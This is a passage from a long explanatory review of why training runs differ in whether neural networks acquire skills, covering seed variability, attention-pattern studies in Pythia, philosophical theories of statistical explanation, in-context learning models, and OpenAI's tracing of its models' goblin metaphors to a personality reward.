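$$\text{average} = 90p + 10(1-p)$$

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
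| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 66% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Between sizes 3 and 4, the chance of success rises by ten percentage points, less than it does between most other consecutive sizes, but the most common score rises from 10% to 90%.

A researcher who trains only one model at each size sees a single score in each row. In about 40% of such series, every run fails up to some size and every larger one succeeds, which looks just like a skill switching on. The switch can come at any of the five steps. In another 59% of series, the score falls at least once as the models get larger.

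Zhao and colleagues found similar variety in a second task, in which networks counted from one number to another. When they followed the same seed number across network sizes, seed 93 gave an abrupt jump and seed 205 gave nearly a straight line. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the jump doesn't mean there is anything special about 93.

There was also a real size threshold, but it was lower than a single series of runs would suggest. No addition network succeeded at the smallest sizes. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other. At those sizes the scores already formed two clusters, though most runs still failed. Someone whose first success came with a much larger network might conclude that the skill needs a network of that size, when a smaller one can sometimes learn it. These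 results partly support both sides of the dispute. There is a minimum size, as Wei and others might expect, but beyond it the chance of success changes smoothly.

On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, which here meant scoring at least 50%. Among the networks that did succeed, scores kept rising with width.

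A single run is therefore poor evidence about a recipe. If two recipes each succeed 30% of the time and a researcher tries each once, there is a 21% chance that the second will succeed where the first failed and look like an improvement. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, point out that variation between runs makes it hard to tell whether a change of settings helped or the run just "got lucky". They cite an earlier study in which researchers raised a language model's test results by 7% over published figures while exploring different seeds.

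### Checking for a mirage

Requiring all the digits to be right is exactly the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and others warned about, so Zhao and colleagues also used a smoother measure. For each sum $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the token that the network predicted worst, and then averaged its loss over all the sums:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i L_i(x)$$

Here $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token of the sum. The measure uses the worst token because a network can get nearly every digit right and still get the sum wrong, which an average over all the digits would hide. It has no threshold, so it falls slightly when the network's predictions improve slightly. The networks still fell into two clusters. In the counting task, the failures were more spread out but still formed a separate peak.

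Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would take too much compute, so the team partly reset an existing model instead. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news and questions.

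When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or higher. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. Random guessing would give 25%, so a model near 0% was not answering in the required form. The skill that varied between runs was therefore mostly giving a valid answer, although models well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. With 10% exam data, a larger version with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or better in every run.

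The split also appeared in the loss on exam questions. According to a statistical test, a distribution with a single hump would produce so clear a split less than once in a thousand times. The loss on the training text, by contrast, formed one smooth hump across the 80 runs, so ordinary variation between runs does not by itself produce two groups. The experiment is limited because the 80 models shared nearly all their starting weights. It shows that fresh randomness in a few layers can decide whether a model relearns a skill, but not that 80 models trained from scratch would split in the same way.

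### When failure is a different skill

In a third experiment, the runs that failed had learned a definite rule. Small transformers, this time trained from scratch, had to turn statements into questions. An English speaker turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" by moving the main auxiliary verb. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The networks were also trained to copy other sentences, whose structure could favour one rule or the other.

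Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks for each setting and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the English rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they applied the wrong rule every time. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the English rule, some runs learned the wrong rule.

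This limits what a success rate can explain. Knowing that most runs learn the English rule helps predict the next run, but it doesn't explain the minority, and it would be wrong to say that those runs failed to learn. Juneja and others had found something similar in the language models that relied either on shared words or on grammar.

### Looking inside at the moment a skill arrives

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what successful networks have that failed ones lack, which counting runs does not show. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each.

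In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, a model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and must predict the missing token. They counted the skill as present if the right token was the model's top prediction, and searched the copies saved during training for the first one that passed. All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied a good deal from seed to seed.

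The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the jump was not an artefact of scoring.

At the same time, some attention heads changed what they attended to. Before the jump, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and the other to the matching number's position in the first string. Together, these two heads let the model find its place in the first string and copy what comes next.

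To test whether these patterns mattered, the team used a form of patching. They ran the later copy of the model on the prompt, recorded one head's attention pattern, and imposed it on the same head in the earlier copy without changing any weights. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, leaving out heads whose attention to the first token had increased everywhere, a common pattern that reveals little about the task. When they imposed the patterns of the top 16 heads at once, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance. Using fewer heads had a smaller effect, so no single head accounted for the skill.

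The earlier copy therefore lacked the attention patterns, while the rest of it was nearly ready to do the task. This is good causal evidence about a short stretch of training. Pythia's saved copies from later in training are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so the experiment shows what was missing shortly before the model learned the skill. It does not show whether attention was also the obstacle much earlier, or in a run that never learned the skill.

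Three other tasks gave similar results: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and choosing "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary. In the John and Mary task, one head moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary". Tigges and colleagues had followed the heads for this task in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but most seeds at around that size never learned to answer correctly on the sentence Baherwani and colleagues used. A circuit study of one trained model can therefore describe a mechanism that many models trained the same way from other seeds lack.

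Each result is based on a single prompt, because even within one model the skill arrived at different times for different prompts. In seven of the largest models, the top 16 heads for several copying prompts had an average overlap of 0.23 on the Jaccard index, compared with about 0.05 for heads picked at random, but in one model the overlap was only 0.07. Ten seeds per size is also a small sample. If three out of ten runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

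### Why attention patterns come late and all at once

Language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce another 16. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. The network has to learn which three determine each output bit.

There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and finding only two of the right three does not help. If the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an answer based on the other two is right half the time, the same as a random guess. Partial progress therefore barely lowers the loss, which probably explains why the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. At each drop, the network had learned one more output bit. Networks trained with different seeds learned the bits in different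 orders and at different times.

When the team pushed the attention heads towards the right inputs, the long flat periods disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately. Without that help, networks had the most trouble when an output depended on about half of the inputs, which is also when there are the most possible combinations. With 32 inputs, they failed to learn nearly all patterns except the simplest within 10,000 steps. More attention heads made learning easier, even when the total width of the network stayed the same.

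Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads mean a better chance that one will find it. If each of $h$ heads has a chance $q$ of finding the pattern during training, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^h$$

With $q$ at 5%, the formula gives a chance of success of 34% for eight heads, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. Larger models have more heads, which could explain why the success rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiments rises smoothly with size, even though each run either has the skill or does not. The formula is too simple for the Pythia tasks, where several heads had to learn patterns that work together, but it suggests a connection between the two studies.

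The mechanism is also only a partial explanation. It identifies what appears along with the skill and suggests how to make the skill appear sooner, but it does not predict which seeds will succeed or at which step. The models had fewer than a billion weights and the skills were elementary, so it is still unknown whether more sophisticated skills depend on attention in the same way.

### If 30% of runs succeed

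Suppose 30% of the training runs that follow a certain recipe produce a network that can add long numbers, and one run has just produced such a network. We can cite the recipe, the size of the network and the 30% rate. Philosophers of science spent years on whether facts like these explain an individual outcome, mostly using medicines and radioactive atoms as examples.

Carl Hempel's *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968) requires an explanation to show that we should have expected the event. If nearly everyone who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection recovers quickly, the penicillin explains why a particular patient did. Hempel set no exact limit, but the probability must be close to 1. If a model's size and training data give it a 30% chance of learning a skill, they would therefore not explain why one run learned it, and the 70% chance of failure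 is hardly high enough to explain why another run didn't. Where all ten Pythia runs learned to repeat a string, size and training data probably would explain why the next run did.

Hempel was so strict because he thought an explanation should not fit the opposite outcome just as well. He imagined that 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, but that 95% of infected people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. If Jones is infected and has the gene, we could "explain" his illness by the first figure or his good health by the second. Hempel's remedy was to use the figure for the most specific group we know Jones belongs to, in this case infected people with the gene.

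For training runs, the most specific group under this rule is the set of runs with the same recipe, seed and repeatable arithmetic, all of which end in the same way. Citing the seed therefore makes the success certain, as Hempel wanted, but it explains almost nothing, because the only way to find out what a seed will do is to run the training. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, makes a similar complaint about barometers. A falling barometer reliably indicates bad weather but doesn't explain it, and even citing the falling air pressure is a poor explanation until someone describes how low pressure brings rain.

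Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the demand for high probability altogether. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, yet the pills explain nothing. On the other hand, only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, a disease of the brain. Few of them do, so paresis is improbable even for them, but the syphilis clearly helps to explain it. What matters for Salmon is whether a factor changes the probability:

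$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{recipe and factor}) \neq P(\text{success} \mid \text{recipe})$$

A full explanation in this style divides the runs into groups until no further factor changes the probability that the skill appears, gives the probability for each group, and identifies the group the run belonged to. In the Qwen experiment, model size and the share of exam questions both change the probability. The same explanation therefore applies to a run that succeeded and a run in the same group that failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports that Salmon accepted this consequence but admitted that many people would find it unintuitive.

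Training runs do not meet Salmon's condition that no further factor makes a difference. As far as physicists know, uranium atoms do meet it, since nothing distinguishes an atom that is about to decay from one that is not. Paresis probably doesn't, because doctors might yet find out which patients are at risk. Training runs are more like the patients, in that their starting weights and data order make a difference, but nobody knows how to use these to sort runs into promising and unpromising ones. The 30% figure may be the best explanation available now, but there is a fuller one to find.

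Railton goes further than Salmon and asks how the chance process works. An atom of uranium-238 has a probability of $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of decaying within time $t$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that physicists can derive from quantum theory. For one year this is about one in 6.5 billion. To explain why a particular atom decayed, Railton would derive this probability from the theory and then add that the atom did decay, by chance. The event's improbability does not make the explanation worse. The idea of attention heads searching for patterns is a first sketch of such a process for training runs, but nobody can yet derive the 30% from it.

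This is difficult to apply to networks because Railton meant it only for truly random events: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". A random number generator only imitates chance. However, in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton, 1981), he allows that statistics can still reveal something about a process that is not random, such as how far an outcome depends on where the process started. A historian who shows that a world war would have come even without the bomb in Sarajevo has said something important about its causes. Similarly, whether a skill appears depends on the details of the starting weights if only 30% of seeds lead to it, but not if every seed does.

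Railton also shows that a factor can belong in an explanation even if it made the event less likely. Suppose healthy weeds almost always survive to the next day, but only 5% of those sprayed with a herbicide do. To explain why one sprayed weed survived, we should mention the spray and the 5% chance, although the spray did not help it survive. Similarly, some wider networks in the counting task were less likely to succeed than narrower ones. If one of these wider networks succeeded, the explanation should include its width and its chance of success, even though its width made success less likely.

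So the same facts can help explain one run's success and another's failure, taken separately. They cannot explain why one run succeeded and its sibling did not, because the recipe, the size and the 30% were the same for both. Railton thinks this kind of question has no answer for two uranium atoms, because nothing made the difference between them, but something did make the difference between the two training runs.

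The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* raises another possibility, that statistical theories explain only probabilities and not individual events. This seems the better way to read the experiments with hundreds of seeds. They explain why a recipe works more often with larger networks or more exam questions, but a single run needs some other kind of explanation. Baherwani and colleagues supply part of that explanation, since a run that learned to repeat the string has attention patterns that the model lacked before. Why only some runs developed those patterns depends on their paths through training, which Stein and Raidl doubt that anyone can fully understand. But part of the answer might be fairly simple. For example, a run may be more likely to succeed if one of its heads happens to start out close to the right pattern. If researchers could confirm that, they could replace the 30% figure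 with a higher one for seeds that start this way and a lower one for the rest.

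## Answers predicted from the training task alone

When nearly every run of a training recipe produces the same behaviour, the training task may be the reason. Researchers can then work out what a good solution to the task would do and predict, without looking at a trained network's weights, that the network will do roughly the same.

Biologists reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to remember places well. Balda and Kamil (1989) found that it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. We can predict the nutcracker's good memory without knowing anything about its brain, but the prediction doesn't tell us how the brain stores the places.

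### Ciphers and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such models spend most of their training predicting the next word of text from the internet, so the researchers expected the probability of a piece of text to affect the models even in tasks where it should not matter.

One of these tasks was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. "Own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Each coded message has one correct answer, so it should make no difference whether that answer is a common sentence or a strange one.

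However, a language model looks for the most probable output given its input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. The second factor has no effect if the decoder is perfect, because the first is then zero for every wrong answer, but it can change the answer of an imperfect decoder. Suppose a coded sentence ends in "a bridge of their bjy". From decoding alone, the model gives odds of 20 to 1 for "owl" over "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable after "a bridge of their". The combined odds are 50 to 1 for "own", although the correct answer is "owl".

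McCoy and colleagues tested this with 100 sentences from a news site, versions with improbable words swapped in, and scrambled versions of the altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a scrambled one. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was scrambled. The researchers also changed single words in ordinary sentences, and both models restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own".

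By similar reasoning, a model should do better at common tasks than at rare ones that are no harder. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, the three most common in internet text, but less than 3% for any other shift. It got 76% right with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. The results did not fully fit the prediction, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common in the text the researchers checked. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

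McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tests to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to work through problems in writing before answering. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4, but the gap between the two kinds of message was no smaller, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38.

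The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared in o1-preview. GPT-4 scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of other words and 3% at using the second letters, whereas o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking for a sorted list of words that all began with "i", o1-preview did better on the common version. It also wrote far more reasoning text for the second-letter task than for the first-letter one, despite making almost no mistakes on either.

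McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to training in reasoning and the remaining gap to training in next-word prediction. This explanation is reasonable, but it would fit almost any result between GPT-4's scores and perfect ones. It is also consistent with a model that decodes every message and so shows no gap in accuracy, because the argument applies only where a model makes errors. A model that did better on improbable sentences than on probable ones would count against it. We can use the explanation to predict which of two cases will be harder, but not to calculate the 51% or the 13%.

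### Predicting the next ball

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that researchers can predict actual numbers in a much simpler setting. They studied in-context learning, a trained network's ability to adapt to its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a language model that reads a few English words with their French translations can often translate the next one.

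In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, a program makes a number of urns, each with its own random proportions of, say, eight types of ball. For every training example, the program picks an urn, then repeatedly draws a ball from it and puts it back. A small transformer learns to predict each ball from the ones before it, with no label showing which urn they came from. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of urns from 4 to 4,096. They also used two other tasks with the same structure. In one, the network had to work out a numerical rule from noisy examples, and in the other it had to label an item.

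There are two ideal ways to predict the next ball. The *memorising predictor* has a list of all the urns used in training. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages the urns' proportions accordingly:

$$P_M(\text{red}) = \sum_d P(\text{urn } d \mid \text{balls so far}) \times (\text{share of red in urn } d)$$

The *generalising predictor* has no list and treats all possible proportions as equally probable beforehand. If $n_{\text{red}}$ of the $n$ balls so far were red and there are $m$ types, its prediction works out to

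$$P_G(\text{red}) = \frac{n_{\text{red}} + 1}{n + m}$$

For example, suppose there are only two colours and the training data came from two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%. The prompt shows five red balls and five blue ones. The generalising predictor gives a 6/12, or 50%, chance that the next ball is red. The memorising predictor gives 24%, because neither urn fits the prompt well but the 20% urn is about 18 times as probable as the other.

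With few urns, the transformers soon behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With a moderate number, they behaved like the generalising predictor first and the memorising one later. Singh and others (2023) had already seen networks lose the ability to generalise in this way. The early generalising is puzzling because the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training data.

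### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues' answer is that the generalising predictor is simpler. It needs only a counting rule, while the memorising predictor needs a table of all the urns. They use an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to a learner's surroundings, given the learner's limitations. In this case, they treat training as if it were a Bayesian comparison of the two predictors. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

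$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha} \, \Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

The first term is the evidence from the data. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is. An ideal learner would make full use of every example, so the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, in which case the evidence grows only as $N^{1-\alpha}$.

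The second term is the penalty for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a computer program, including any table it needed, compressed it with four standard tools and took the smallest file size as its complexity. $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the difference between the two predictors' sizes after each is raised to the power $\beta$ and multiplied by a constant. If $\beta$ were 1, each extra bit would halve a predictor's probability before training.

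The predicted output is then an average of the two predictors' outputs, $M$ and $G$:

$$\text{prediction} = \sigma(\eta)\, M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\, G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

For the prompt with five red and five blue balls, this example uses invented values of 0.5 for $\alpha$, 0.05 for $\gamma \, \Delta L$ and 5 for the complexity penalty.

| Training steps | Evidence | Evidence minus penalty ($\eta$) | Weight on memorising | Predicted chance of red |
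|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 1% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 8% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 37% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% | 24% |

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor dominates. The evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays the same, so memorising eventually takes over. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma \, \Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

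If adding urns doubled the penalty to 10, the switch would come at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. The actual delay would be even longer, because adding urns also makes the two predictors' outputs more alike, which reduces $\Delta L$. This explains why networks trained on very many urns seem never to memorise.

### How close the predictions came

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, separately for each of 72 combinations of task and settings, using the outputs of 11 training runs that differed in the number of urns or their equivalent. They fitted the numbers to 80% of the combinations of training time and urn count and kept the rest for testing. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs on the numerical task. On the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97, and on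 the labelling task the agreement was 0.92. An earlier method by Park and others (2024) also described networks as mixtures of ideal predictors, but it fitted every weight in the mixture separately, which would have taken over 900 adjustable numbers for many of these 72 cases.

The formula also correctly predicted that a network drifts slowly towards memorising even when it trains on many tasks. This contradicted Raventós and others (2024), who had claimed that, with enough tasks, a network keeps getting closer to the generalising predictor however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues found the drift when they compared the network's distance from each predictor, instead of looking only at its distance from the generalising one.

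The two ideal predictors come from the training task alone, but the predictions also depend on three numbers that the researchers had to fit to the networks' own outputs. The test cases came from the same grid as the cases used for fitting. Still, the formula does not depend on the random seed, and it could hardly have fitted so many runs so well if a run's starting weights had largely decided which predictor it came to resemble. Starting weights do seem to have decided which networks could add long numbers.

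It fails in several places:

- At the very start of training, the formula implies that an untrained network generalises perfectly, which is absurd. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once a network's outputs are close to some mixture of the two predictors, and they chose the cut-off by rule of thumb.
- In three versions of the labelling task, the two programs compressed to about the same size, although the networks clearly favoured memorising. The researchers multiplied the generalising program's size by five to make the formula fit.
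- Many networks stopped short of memorising fully. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some cases, but in one of them a longer warm-up at the start of training, 5,000 steps instead of 500, largely undid the benefit.
- The formula has so far been worked out only for prompts drawn from the urns in the training data, or their equivalent in the other tasks.

The choice of predictors can also be a problem, because researchers who start from a list of ideal strategies may miss the one a network actually uses. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network could solve either by recalling facts stored in its weights or by using its prompt. It reports that the network eventually settled on an unexpected strategy that combined the two. The strategies also helped each other develop, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues'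 formula they only compete.

### Same answers, different workings

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, but the networks' answers on examples like those in training could not show which of two rules they had learned. No set of tests can distinguish methods that give the same answers on all of them, or reveal a behaviour that none of them triggers.

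The transformers in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments probably did not all use the same mechanism. Earlier researchers had traced generalisation in some labelling tasks to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier match in the prompt and copy what came after it. The transformer trained on the urn task had only one layer and never developed such heads, yet it made the same shift from generalising to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues count this in favour of their approach, since an explanation based on induction heads could not cover both cases. This is a fair point about why the shift happens, but because their account applies regardless of mechanism, it cannot be used to identify which parts of a given network to look at.

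The formula also doesn't show that a network contains two predictors and averages them. If a transformer gives red a 37% chance, it may have calculated 24% and 50% and taken the midpoint, or it may have done a single calculation that gives a number in between. Wurgaft and colleagues believe that the accuracy of their predictions supports the faithfulness of their model. It does support what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, but it is weak evidence that the network's intermediate steps match the model's. McCoy and colleagues are more careful, saying in a footnote that they do not claim language models actually calculate the two factors in Bayes' rule, only that the models should behave somewhat as if they did.

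An account of this kind explains why a good learner with certain limitations would behave as the network does. It does not explain how the network produces that behavior or why it has those limitations. Wurgaft and colleagues take the preference for simple solutions from earlier research and do not explain how training produces it. They acknowledge this and suggest that other researchers look for the answer in the network's circuits or in how its weights change during training.

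### Whether an approximate account explains anything

Some philosophers would say that an account like this is not an explanation. Many philosophers require everything in a scientific explanation to be true, and Páez starts from this requirement in *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence). Simplified models of a network don't meet it. Páez quotes a well-known argument by Rudin (2019) that if a simplified model matched the original completely, it would be the original, and nobody would need both.

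Páez argues that listing the network's real weights would not help, because we can't verify which weights produced an output when many different settings do equally well. For example, the ten neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, in more than 3.6 million ways without changing any output. But this is a problem only for someone who has to infer the weights from the network's behaviour, since anyone who has the network can read them. The argument is therefore much stronger against treating a behavioural account as a description of the mechanism than against mechanistic accounts.

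Páez also rejects mechanistic explanations of networks, arguing that a network's calculations are mathematical and involve no real causes. This seems too strict. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the capital in its answer changed to match, which seems to be a case of cause and effect.

Páez thinks simplified models can still provide *understanding*, which Páez defines by what people can do with it, such as working out what would happen if something were different. A short list of if-then rules for estimating a patient's risk of a stroke can pass this test even if it is only roughly right. Some popular methods fail it. In an experiment by van der Waa and others (2021), people who saw examples of how a different input would have changed a system's advice were no better at predicting its advice in new situations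 than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor behind a piece of advice, but no better at predicting new advice.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate accounts as a legitimate source of scientific knowledge. Oh is replying to Rudin and other critics, not to Páez, but the dispute is over the same condition. Oh proposes *bounded factivity*, meaning that an account can be true within limits that its makers state. Scientists already work this way when they use models that leave out friction or treat planets as points. Oh also argues that understanding is *mediated*, meaning that it comes from going back and forth between a model's behaviour, the methods for interpreting it, what experts already know, and new tests.

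Oh's main example is a study by Klein and others (2024), who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Approximate interpretation methods suggested that the best network relied less on insulin-producing cells, which are usually suspected in the disease, than on other cells and nerves. The methods also pointed to fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with diabetes.

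This is a good example of a useful approximation, but it helped to explain diabetes, not the network. The measurements would be just as valuable if the interpretation of the network had been wrong. Oh distinguishes between understanding a model and understanding the thing it models, and defends approximate methods mainly as a way to understand the thing modeled. He leaves out generative models such as chatbots, and concedes that bounded factivity does not yet include a measure of how close an approximation has to be.

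Páez and Oh both accept that a false but useful simplification can help people understand a system. They disagree mostly about whether to call it an explanation. Páez says that most models in the natural and social sciences are not strictly true either, so if simplified accounts of networks don't count as explanations, much of physics doesn't either.

Wurgaft and colleagues' account needs less leniency than this dispute suggests. Their transformers' outputs do stay close to a certain mixture of two predictors, on prompts like those in training and after the early part of training. The evidence doesn't show that the transformers calculate this mixture. The account also does fairly well on Páez's test of understanding, because a reader can use it to work out what would happen with twice as many urns or ten times as much training. But predicting the effect of removing an attention head would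 require examining the network's internals.

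## OpenAI's search for the cause of its models' goblin metaphors

Wurgaft and colleagues could predict a network's answers because they knew what a good solution to its training task would do. This approach doesn't help with behaviour that the task gives no reason to expect. From late 2025, the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, though answering questions well doesn't require this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause in the models' training history.

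### From a verbal tic to a reward

OpenAI first checked for the metaphors in November 2025, after users complained that its newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company searched the model's responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming. OpenAI thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

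A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger increase. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which it applied through a system prompt (instructions the company places before the conversation). PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report with the same title as OpenAI's account, gives figures from one of the company's charts. With the "Nerdy" personality, goblin mentions were 3,881% higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, or about 40 times as frequent. They rose by 737% with "Quirky" and 265% with "Friendly", and fell with "Efficient" and "Professional".

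Nerdy's system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who enjoys the strangeness of the world. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its share of the mentions was therefore almost 27 times its share of the responses. Compared with all other responses, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins:

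$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

For example, if 40,000 responses mentioned goblins 300 times, 200 of those mentions would be in the 1,000 Nerdy responses, or one for every five responses. The other 39,000 responses would contain 100 mentions, or one for every 390 responses.

OpenAI then looked at how it had trained the models. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI had designed one of the rewards to encourage the Nerdy style. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the answers with creatures. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with higher rewards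 for the creature answers in 16 of them. If each of 21 datasets had an independent 50% chance of showing higher rewards for the creature answers, 16 or more would do so only about 1.3% of the time.

This could explain the goblins in Nerdy responses, but OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, and a third of the mentions came from responses without it. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

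OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the playful answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When OpenAI searched the examples used for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were appropriate in context.

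In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

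*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post published shortly before OpenAI gave this explanation, reported evidence against it. The post describes about an hour of testing with short prompts, with ten answers from each model. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and none of its ten replies about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin. The post took this as evidence against a side effect of reinforcement learning, and tentatively favoured a weak habit that coding sometimes brings out. But the habit mainly affected metaphors, which can't appear in a one-word answer. Ten replies are also too few to detect a rare habit, because if 1% of replies contain a goblin, there is about a 90% chance that ten replies contain none.

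### Changing the cause to see whether the effect changes

OpenAI's explanation is a causal claim about the models' training history. The philosopher Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if the conditions did. On this view, the reward helps explain the goblin metaphors if changing it would have changed how often they appeared.

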